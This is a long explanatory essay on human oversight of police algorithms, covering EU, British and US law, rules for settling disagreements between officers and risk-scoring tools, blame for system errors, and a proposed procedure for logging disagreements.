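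A national centre could solve some of the problems that Veale and colleagues found. Small forces cannot each employ people who know how a model fails, but 50 specialists at the centre could test a tool once and send a list of its faults to all 43 forces in England and Wales. Local staff would still have to supply facts the specialists could not know, such as that a burglar in Durham was arrested at noon.

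The government's policy on human checking is mostly about responsibility. Forces must assess algorithms before deploying them and clearly define who is accountable for the AI's performance and the use of its output, according to Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing* (2026). Clear accountability would have helped in the West Midlands, where everyone could assume someone else had checked. Police chiefs have also agreed a covenant under which AI should support human judgement, not replace it. Karanasios (2026), in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, calls this a step in the right direction but warns that it can backfire if officers treat recommendations as objective truth. He wants training that prepares officers to question AI output regularly.

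An officer who is accountable and well trained still needs time to check the system's output. The government and the police chiefs have promoted the centre mainly as a way to save time. Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) promises that officers will "spend less time behind a desk", where most checking happens. When ministers announced the funding in January, the police chiefs expected AI to do more than six million hours of work a year, equivalent to freeing 3,000 officers, according to the NPCC's *AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026).

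That works out at 2,000 hours per officer. If checking the output took a tenth as long as the work itself, it would need 600,000 hours a year, or 300 of the 3,000 officers. The saving would still be very large, but forces would have to set those hours aside before using the saved time for patrols or to cut budgets, and protect them in the next round of savings.

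## What does the law require of the person in the middle?

EU and British law restrict decisions made by software alone more tightly than those in which a person takes part, so lawmakers and courts have had to work out what counts as taking part. Their answers mostly concern what the person must know and be allowed to do. They give much less guidance on workload, such as how an analyst should review hundreds of alerts in a few days.

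### Predictions the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

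The ban has an exception for systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, but that assessment must already rest on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. If a program picks out a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts, an officer's agreement with the result does not make the prediction lawful. If a witness had seen the man climbing out of a window and detectives already suspected him, they could use software to help assess the case.

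The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also explain the word "solely". A police force can avoid the ban by basing the prediction on more than profiling, but what it adds must be "real, substantial and meaningful". In one of the Commission's examples, a tool rates children as likely offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high rating. If police then register and monitor the children, the tool is probably illegal.

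The exception could still cover many of the tools police have used. In its draft examples for police AI, the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page treats a past conviction, or detention on suspicion of a crime, as the kind of verifiable fact the exception requires. On that reading, the ban mainly protects people with no police record, and software like Durham's HART, which scored people after arrest, would be lawful if it met the Act's other requirements.

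The EU's Court of Justice has been more specific about what a human assessment must involve. Its 2022 *Ligue des droits humains* ruling, on software that screens airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime, requires a person to review every match individually, using objective criteria, looking for false positives and making sure the results do not discriminate. According to the judgment, reviewers had rejected at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019. The European Commission suggests that the ruling may help interpret the AI Act's exception. If so, the "gut feeling" that many PRECOBS operators cited would not be enough in a case about a person.

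### Crime maps are mostly left out

The ban does not cover place-based predictions, and they are probably not "high-risk" either. The AI Act applies that term to uses that are legal but subject to strict duties, including human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the relevant police categories do not cover the mapping of locations. Under this draft, a map of burglary risk is not high-risk as long as the system does not profile individuals.

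The Act's oversight duties would then not apply to most analysts who check crime maps, and a force could send the maps straight to patrol cars without breaking those rules. This may change, because the guidelines are still a draft. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The Commission must also consider each year whether to amend the lists of banned and high-risk uses, according to a Council of the EU document.

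Place-based and person-based prediction are hard to separate in practice. The Commission regards a system as person-based if it uses the risk score of a man's neighbourhood to predict whether he will offend. But at the Dutch station Waardenburg studied, analysts added the suspects after the software had produced its map. The high-risk label depends on the purpose the provider intended, so a map can fall outside that category even if someone later attaches a name and photograph to a red square. Data protection law would still apply to the name and photograph.

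### What an overseer must be able to do

Person-based scores are usually high-risk. The European Commission calls software that assesses the danger to a victim of domestic violence a "classic example". A company can't avoid the label by promising that a human will make the final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that oversight is a duty for high-risk systems and doesn't exempt them from the category.

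VioGén might fall outside the AI Act for a different reason. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so whether it covers a fixed formula like the original VioGén's could depend on how the designers arrived at the weights, although a wrong score is just as dangerous to the woman either way.

For tools that are high-risk, the Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, here the police force. Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to:

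- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the police force to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The force must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

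These duties are not yet in force for police tools. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, which gives these dates:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | 2 February 2025 |
| Oversight duties for high-risk police tools | 2 December 2027 |
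| The same duties for public authorities' tools already in use by then | 2 August 2030 |

An older tool has to comply by the last date, or sooner if its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. Without such a change, a force could install a risk score in November 2027 and wait almost three years before meeting the oversight duties.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. These are meant to turn phrases such as "effectively overseen" into specifications a company can follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. The rest were still in development.

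### Two people to confirm a face

The AI Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, which includes picking faces out of a crowd. Police may do this live in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. When such a system identifies someone, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

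The two-person rule would have prevented one of the failures in the London trials, where officers on the street stopped people whose matches the control room had rejected. Either reviewer can block a stop by refusing to confirm the match. The word "separately" also matters, because a second officer who only sees that a colleague has approved the match adds little. However, both reviewers can come from the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system, according to the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

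But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law deems it disproportionate. A government could use such a law to remove the second reviewer from police work, where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest.

A weaker rule covers searches of recorded images, such as when police compare a still from a shop's camera with a database. Police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the result. One person with a good independent reason for the decision would satisfy that rule.

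### When following the score becomes the decision

An older EU law, the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, already applies to many police decisions. Article 11 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. EU countries must prohibit these decisions unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the person's right to have a human at the police force intervene.

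A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice made it harder for a force to get around the word "solely" by having an officer click "approve" on every score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

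The court was worried about a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

SCHUFA was decided under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, which does not govern police work against crime. But Article 11 uses very similar language, so the reasoning probably carries over. If so, a force that nearly always follows its tool could not defend its decisions just by pointing to the officer who signed the form. It would need a law authorising such automated decisions, and the people affected could demand that someone review their case properly.

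It is less clear which police forces meet the "draws strongly" test. The test is about reliance, and a high agreement rate is weak evidence of reliance. Spanish officers keep VioGén's score in about 95% of cases, which seems similar to what the German banks did, but officers may also agree with a tool because it is usually right. A court that looked only at the rate could penalise a force for having a good tool.

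The ruling does little for people who live in a square the system marks red, because sending a patrol car down their street is not normally a decision about any one of them, even if they all see more of the police as a result.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed Britain's rules on automated decisions, and the new provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A police decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, a force must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling.

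This is a better test than whether a person was present, as the Act's rules for the intelligence services show. Under those rules, a decision is automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An intelligence officer who has a "reject" button but never considers using it would therefore satisfy the rules, though the same conduct by a police officer should fail the stricter test.

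A police force that approves scores without thinking has not necessarily broken the law, but it has made an automated decision and owes people certain safeguards. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, explains that police can now make significant automated decisions about people in more circumstances than before, as long as they apply these safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and challenge it, and provide human intervention if the person asks for it.

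The rules are tighter for sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone. A significant decision based on such data may not be solely automated unless the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises it. If a street stop counts as a significant decision, which is arguable, officers could not simply act on every facial recognition alert.

An exemption also lets the police skip the usual safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid harming an investigation, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement "as soon as reasonably practicable". If software put a man on a list for repeated home visits, as in Pasco County, and the force didn't tell him why because that might alert an accomplice, officers could knock on his door several times before anyone reviewed the decision. How soon the review must happen will depend on future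 guidance and court cases, according to *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* by the law firm Kennedys.

The Act does not define "meaningful". The government can define it through regulations, which Parliament would have to approve. It could in principle say whether a 72-second look at an alert counts as meaningful.

### Human review did not save South Wales Police

British courts have considered human review most directly in the case of Ed Bridges, who challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. One reason was that it had never properly checked the software for racial or sex bias, as the public sector equality duty required.

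The lower court had been reassured that an officer examined each match before anyone acted on it, but the Court of Appeal was not. It reasoned that the equality duty concerns the process a public body follows, and that people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify faces. A force must therefore test its software for bias even if every officer who uses it is conscientious. An individual reviewer could hardly discover such a bias, because it shows up only across many cases.

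The court also objected that the force's policies did not set clear enough limits on individual officers' freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework for police facial recognition in December 2025.

British forces also have a checklist called ALGO-CARE, which Oswald and colleagues proposed in their 2018 article on HART and which the National Police Chiefs' Council has recommended. The letters stand for advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. Under "advisory", a force has to ask whether a human officer keeps the discretion to decide. Under other headings, it considers how people can challenge a result and whether it regularly checks the tool's accuracy. The force answers these questions itself, and because ALGO-CARE is only guidance, a poor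 answer does not make a tool illegal.

### Can a forecast justify a stop in the United States?

American law addresses the same issue through the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), officers have needed more than a hunch to briefly stop someone on suspicion of a crime; they need specific facts they can state.

A forecast about a place can probably contribute to those facts but not replace them. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough on its own to justify a stop, but can count alongside other facts, such as the man's sudden flight from the police in that case. A red square is essentially a computed claim that an area is high-crime for one evening. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether such a claim deserves more weight than an officer's.

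The forecast should probably carry little weight against any one person. A red square in the invented city has a 5% chance of a burglary that evening. If 200 people pass through and any burglar is one of them, the chance that a given passer-by is the burglar is 0.05 ÷ 200, or 1 in 4,000. In an average square with the same number of people, it would be 1 in 100,000. A passer-by in the red square is therefore 25 times as likely to be a burglar, but stopping any one of them would still almost certainly be a mistake.

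In *United States v. Curry* (2020), a federal appeals court discussed predictive policing but did not have to decide how much weight to give a forecast. Officers in Richmond, Virginia, were patrolling a housing estate after several recent shootings when they heard gunfire and stopped a group of men walking nearby. The court held that the stop was unlawful because the officers had no reason to suspect these men in particular. In separate opinions, the judges argued about whether predictive policing helps such neighbourhoods or provides an excuse for racial profiling.

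A judge can examine an officer's reasons more closely here than under most of the European rules, but only after the stop, and usually only if the police found something they want to use as evidence. If officers stop, search and release someone, that person has little reason to go to court.

New American rules on human review mainly cover other uses of AI. Since January 2026, California has required officers who use AI to write a police report to disclose it and sign a statement that they have checked the contents. Utah passed a similar law in 2025. A White House memorandum from April 2025 requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, which include ICE but not city police departments. None of these requires an analyst to check a local police department's crime map.

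### Permission to disagree

The rules differ in many ways, but most share the same omissions:

| Rule | Can the person disagree? | Staffing and time | Whose view prevails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, and stop the system | "Necessary support" | Not specified |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Yes | Two people, no minimum time | Either can block action |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Implied by the right to human intervention | Not specified | Not specified |
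| UK police rules | Implied by "meaningful" | Late review must be prompt | Not specified |
| US law on stops | Yes, the officer needs her own reasons | Not specified | A judge, afterwards |

Staffing is the issue that Article 26 of the AI Act comes closest to resolving. An analyst with 72 seconds per alert could argue that she lacks the "necessary support" it requires. Her force could reply that the next paragraph preserves its freedom to organise its own resources for oversight. Her argument seems stronger, because that freedom doesn't allow the force to provide too few resources. But the Act sets no figure that would settle the dispute, and no court has applied these duties to a police force yet.

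It is reasonable that the law sets no minimum time for a review, because the same articles cover hiring software, exam grading and border checks, and even within a police station a sensible minimum would vary. Looking up whether a suspect is in custody takes seconds, while reading a family's file can take an hour. A ten-minute rule would waste time on the first and cut short the second. Lawmakers could instead require forces to estimate how long a proper check takes and show that they have the staff for it.

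The law also leaves open whose view prevails. Article 14 requires that the overseer can override the system, but it does not stop a supervisor from overriding the overseer, as ICE supervisors did when officers ordered a release. Spain's rule that officers may raise a VioGén score but never lower it is a harder case. If the Act applies to VioGén, the rule may conflict with Article 14, which says the overseer must be able to reverse the system's output in "any particular situation". Spain could answer that the article also limits these powers to what is "appropriate and proportionate", and that a one-way rule is proportionate when a score that is too low may lead to a death. That reading seems reasonable, but it means that even the overseer's power to disagree with the system can be limited.

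Much will depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. With a checklist, regulators would confirm that officers attended a course and that the screen has an override button. In an experiment, they could insert wrong scores into a sample of old cases and count how many the officers catch. The analyst with 72 seconds would probably fail that experiment, despite passing the checklist.

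Article 26 requires forces to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to calculate how often officers override a score, but not to find out whether they were right to override a two-year forecast like HART's. The article also says the period must suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could insist on a longer one.

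## Who should have the last word?

The law usually requires that a person be able to disagree with a system, but it rarely settles which of them then prevails. Police forces have tried four rules: the officer's professional judgement always prevails, officers are expected to follow the system's ranking unless they can give a reason not to, officers can raise a risk level but never lower it, or a third person decides. The best rule depends largely on what the officer and the system disagree about.

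### Four rules

Avon and Somerset Police, an English force, has deployed 40 to 50 models since 2013 and leaves the final decision to officers. Its *Data science* web page explains that the models support decisions, but that each decision is "finalised by an officer". The analytics lead at a regional force in the study by Veale and colleagues likewise said that professional judgement always overrides the system.

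Cardoso (2026), writing for the British civil liberties group Liberty in *Police use of AI*, argues that because somebody has to be responsible, decisions must rest with a human "and so must liability". She also wants limits on officers' discretion. She calls for new laws and describes a detective in Derbyshire who allegedly gave an AI chatbot biased prompts while preparing evidence.

An officer who meets a victim may notice something that isn't covered on any form. The victim can also question the officer and complain about her, which is hard to do with a formula. But an officer who never has to give a reason can ignore the system whenever she disagrees with it. A modeller in a national justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that a model's output may be "only used when it aligns with the intuition" of the user. The tool then changes hardly any decisions and mostly makes officers more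 confident in the ones they would have made anyway.

The regional force's ethics committee instead advised officers to work down the ranked list of vulnerable victims in order. This is compatible with "judgement always overrides" only if the list is the default and an officer needs a reason to depart from it. A woman then keeps her place on the list even if the officer finds her difficult or knows her husband socially. But mistakes in the ranking also go uncorrected unless someone has a reason to question them.

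Stated reasons are of little use if nobody reads them. Officers' willingness to follow instructions also doesn't show that the instructions are good. Veale and colleagues heard that police helicopter pilots resented software that told them where to fly, while motorcycle officers were happy to be sent from one high-risk area to the next because they kept catching people.

The argument for Spain's raise-only rule is that a VioGén score that is too low can lead to a woman's death, while one that is too high mostly wastes police time. The rule also protects her when officers at a busy station want fewer high-risk cases.

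But raising one woman's risk level can take police time from others. Suppose a unit has 40 hours a week for 20 high-risk women, or two hours each. Officers then raise another 20 women to high risk, each time for a sensible reason. Unless the unit gets more staff, each woman now gets one hour, including those in the greatest danger. Spain limits this problem by reassessing cases regularly, because new answers can lower a woman's risk level.

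A rule that lets officers raise a score but not lower it makes sense when a high score brings help. When a high score brings searches, repeated home visits or detention, the same rule would let officers add to these burdens but never reduce them. For those tools, it would be better to let an officer lower a score alone but require a colleague's agreement to raise one. However, a wrongly lowered score may leave a future victim unprotected.

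A third person, such as an analyst or supervisor, has no earlier judgement to defend. She also sees many cases, so she can notice if one officer dismisses every complaint from a particular estate. Police in England and Wales do something similar with domestic abuse. According to the College of Policing's guidance, *Risks and vulnerabilities*, a second assessor considers the grade the first officer gave.

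However, some forces refer a case for this second look only if the first grade was high enough. In Greater Manchester, a specialist who saw only the cases with high grades would have missed about nine in ten of the violent ones. Forces also need enough specialists to review the cases. Norwegian police rely on specialist analysts to assess partner violence, and in Oslo the share of cases assessed reportedly fell from almost all in 2023 to 30% in 2024 because posts were vacant.

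### What are they disagreeing about?

Suppose software estimates an 8% chance that a man will attack his former partner in the next month. Three officers object. One has learned that the man went to prison yesterday. Another has only the information the software used, but thinks the man's drinking should count for more. The third accepts the 8% but doesn't want to send a patrol car, because the woman has asked the police to stay away.

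The officer who knows about the prison sentence disagrees with the system over a fact, which can be looked up. Whoever can produce the record should prevail, regardless of rank. If nobody can confirm the sentence by the end of the shift, the force should keep the more protective level until someone does. Even Spain's strict rule makes an exception for such facts. Under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's protocol, police can stop active monitoring at any risk level when the man is in custody and can't get near the woman, as long as they record the reason and tell the court.

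The officer who worries about the drinking disagrees with the system about a forecast, so who gets the last word should depend on their track records. If the system has predicted better than officers on this task, the force should follow its ranking, because weighing the same facts differently is a poor reason to depart from it. If nobody has compared them, the force should not defer to the system by default. The force might still let her raise the level where a missed attack is much worse than a wasted visit.

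The third officer's objection is about what the police ought to do, so a better forecast would not answer it. Veale and colleagues point out that even "treat all crime equally" has more than one meaning. Suppose a force has ten patrol cars and expects 90 burglaries in one district and 10 in another. Using the same forecast, it could send all ten cars to the first district, where each will be near the most crime, or it could send nine there and one to the other, so that both districts have the same number of cars per expected burglary.

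The chief should make a choice like that in public, so that it doesn't depend on who is on duty, and officers should follow it even if they would have chosen differently. But the officer who has spoken to a particular woman is better placed to decide how to respond to her wishes, including whether a phone call would be safer than a marked car outside her door.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, similarly argues that governments may use a well-tested algorithm for a pure prediction, but that people should make decisions that require balancing a prediction against other goals.

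Officers may present a disagreement about policy as a disagreement about a forecast. The US immigration officers who rejected more low-risk ratings after their union endorsed Trump were formally disputing forecasts, but some of them were probably disagreeing about policy. Modellers make policy choices too. A modeller in a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that a senior academic had asked why the model left out race when race predicted reoffending so well. The modeller called leaving it out "an ethical decision".

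### How many needless visits is one attack worth?

Suppose a force has to decide which women at risk should get a visit this month. It considers a missed attack 20 times as bad as a needless visit, and assumes for now that a visit always prevents an attack. If a woman's risk is p, the expected costs are:

staying away = 20 × p

visiting = 1 × (1 − p)

These are equal when p is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the force should visit every woman whose risk is higher than that. For the woman with an 8% risk, the expected loss is 1.6 from staying away and 0.92 from visiting, so the force should visit her.

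Someone who thinks a missed attack is only five times as bad would visit only women whose risk is above 1/6 (16.7%), and would leave her off the list. The table shows what each view means for 1,000 women, of whom 700 have a 2% risk, 200 an 8% risk and 100 a 25% risk.

| One missed attack is as bad as | Visit above | Visits | Needless visits | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 needless visits | 16.7% | 100 | 75 | 30 |
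| 20 needless visits | 4.8% | 300 | 259 | 14 |
| 100 needless visits | 1.0% | 1,000 | 945 | 0 |

Every row uses the same forecasts. Even if all of them are perfectly accurate, people who accept them can still disagree about 900 visits.

A model cannot settle how much weight an attack should carry, because it learns from records of who attacked whom, and those records do not contain that judgment. It could estimate the weight implied by the force's past decisions, but that would only show what the force used to do. Designers can write a weight into the software, as HART's did, but then they have made the choice, even if officers later experience it as a result the computer produced.

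Research can help estimate how many attacks the visits prevent, which also affects the threshold. If visits prevent only half of the attacks, the benefit of each visit halves and the threshold rises to about 9%, so the women with an 8% risk no longer qualify. The force should find out how well visits work before it argues about how to weigh them against attacks.

Staffing can also determine how many needless visits a missed attack is worth, without anyone discussing it. A force that can make only 150 visits will see all the women at 25% risk but only some of those at 8%. It is acting as if one missed attack were worth about 11.5 needless visits (92 ÷ 8). If the chief has publicly said 20, the force either needs more staff or should admit that it can't carry out its policy.

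An officer who thinks the official risk threshold for protection is wrong should tell the chief. If she quietly applies her own, two women with the same risk will get different protection depending on who is working that night.

### Can a human check make a bad tool look safe?

Green has a more basic objection to all four rules. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that they rely on oversight people mostly can't provide. In the research he reviews, people defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and often do no better when the advice comes with an explanation. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. It is also odd for an agency to buy a tool because it predicts better than its staff, and then ask the same staff to catch the tool's mistakes.

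Promising a human check that doesn't work does harm, because it reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it should have rejected. Green's clearest example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, since it can only improve sentencing by changing some. A police force faces the same problem when it tells the public not to worry about its software because officers always decide.

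Green would make agencies justify a tool in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. He favours a ban on predictive policing and police facial recognition, because he thinks they would be unjust even if they were accurate and well supervised.

One reply is that oversight fails under bad conditions, which can be improved. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that a person can oversee a system effectively if she understands the situation and has the power to change the outcome. Green's own survey includes a study of a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

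Even a poor check can be better than none. In the early London facial recognition trials, officers judged matches to be correct about three times as often as they were, which Green cites as a failure. Their check still prevented some wrongful stops, although it did not make the technology good enough to use.

Review by an institution can be as hollow as review by an officer. Avon and Somerset Police state that their data science ethics group reviews each product and project. But according to Cardoso, when someone requested records in 2023, the force replied that the group had held no meetings because no model had raised potential ethical issues. She also reports that two of the risk-scoring models in Bristol were quietly shut down after years of use because their scores were inaccurate. Green could fairly answer that this group was internal, whereas his proposal requires public approval.

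Green is right that "an officer will check it" is a bad reason to adopt a tool. A force should first find out how much harm the tool would do if officers missed most of its errors. But a force that follows his proposal still needs a rule for disagreements. Even a tool that has passed every test and won a public vote will eventually make a mistake, such as sending a patrol to look for a burglar who is already in custody.

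### Who takes the blame?

The person with the last word is the obvious person to blame, whether or not she could have known better. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares someone in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects a system by taking the blame for it, even though she barely controlled it.

One of Elish's cases is the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down. Operators had shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a pipe that then clogged.

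Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. According to Green, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. The companies behind the system also blamed the operators. The detective should have investigated properly, but the chief had chosen to give detectives a system that, by his own admission, was wrong 96% of the time.

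A rule that the officer always decides carries the greatest risk that she will be blamed for the system's mistakes, because it puts her name on every decision. A rule that she must follow the system's ranking makes it tempting to blame the computer instead. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that once a system has a known error rate, people may treat each mistake within it as unavoidable, although somebody decided that the rate was acceptable. If officers are required to follow the ranking, an officer who departs from it should be accountable for her reasons, and the people who approved the ranking should be accountable when she follows it.

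Under Spain's rule, an officer who saw signs of danger and didn't raise a low score should answer for that, but she can't be blamed for a needlessly high score that she wasn't allowed to lower. When a supervisor decides, the supervisor should answer, though the three people involved can easily end up blaming each other. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about technology for managing emergencies, distinguishes between cases where nobody can be blamed, cases where nobody can explain the decision, and cases where nobody was in a position to prevent the harm. A woman whom the police failed to protect may care as much about getting an explanation as about who is to blame.

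Faas and colleagues use two conditions from philosophy to help determine who is responsible. A person is responsible for a bad outcome only if she understood enough about the situation and her actions contributed to the outcome. An officer who ignored a knife threat in her own notes meets both conditions. An analyst who had 72 seconds per alert and missed something that takes 12 minutes to find does not meet both, and the manager who set that limit bears more responsibility than she does.

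One experiment suggests that people notice when they have no real choice. In it, 274 volunteers supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time they saw six possible actions, but for some volunteers the software blocked all but four, two or one. After a crash, volunteers with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

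Every volunteer could also reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting would not have saved the drone. Screens that offer officers only "accept" and "reject" could have the same problem. An officer who doubts a score needs a useful alternative, such as sending someone to talk to the woman again. The volunteers were not police officers and nothing real was at stake, so the result is only weak evidence of how officers would feel. Feeling responsible is also different from deciding well. The volunteers with one option made the most accurate decisions, because the software had left them the right one.

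### Keeping a record of disagreements

Whichever rule a force chooses, it can find out whether the rule works only if it records disagreements before anyone knows how they turned out. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. In a random share of cases, the officer records her own judgement before the software shows her its score.
2. The software then stores her view, its own score and the final decision, with the time of each. Nobody can edit them later.
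3. If the views differ, she marks whether the disagreement is over a fact, a forecast or what to do, and gives her reason in a sentence.
4. Each week, a reviewer reads a random sample of disagreements and agreements without knowing the outcomes.
5. Once the outcomes are known, the force tells officers, analysts and developers who was right and publishes a summary.

The workload is manageable: reviewing ten disagreements and ten agreements a week, at 12 minutes each, would take four hours. The sample includes agreements so that officers who voice disagreement with the system are not the only ones under scrutiny.

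Recording the officer's view first prevents the score from shaping it. For a related reason, a tax agency in the study by Veale and colleagues did not show auditors which risk indicators applied to a taxpayer, in case the indicators guided their investigations.

The three categories make the record useful. If officers keep reporting that suspects are already in custody, the developers should connect the software to the custody records. If officers keep making one type of forecast more accurately than the system, the model needs improvement, or officers should have more say over that type. Disagreements about what to do should go to the chief, because retraining the model won't resolve them.

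A log that names the officer could also make it easier to blame her for the system's failures. It should therefore record how long she had to decide and how many other cases were waiting. Managers should not punish an honest override that turns out badly, or officers will stop overriding the system.

The evidence that these steps help is uneven. Making a judgement before seeing the system's suggestion has the best support, and Green reports that it can improve decisions in experiments. He says researchers still needed to evaluate other measures, including written reasons and a supervisor's approval. The American immigration officers had to give written reasons, but when they disagreed with the system, it was still mostly in favour of detention. The London facial recognition trials offer more encouraging evidence for reporting results back, because officers seem to have grown more sceptical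 after seeing false matches. They could have learned the same thing from regular reports, with fewer mistaken stops.
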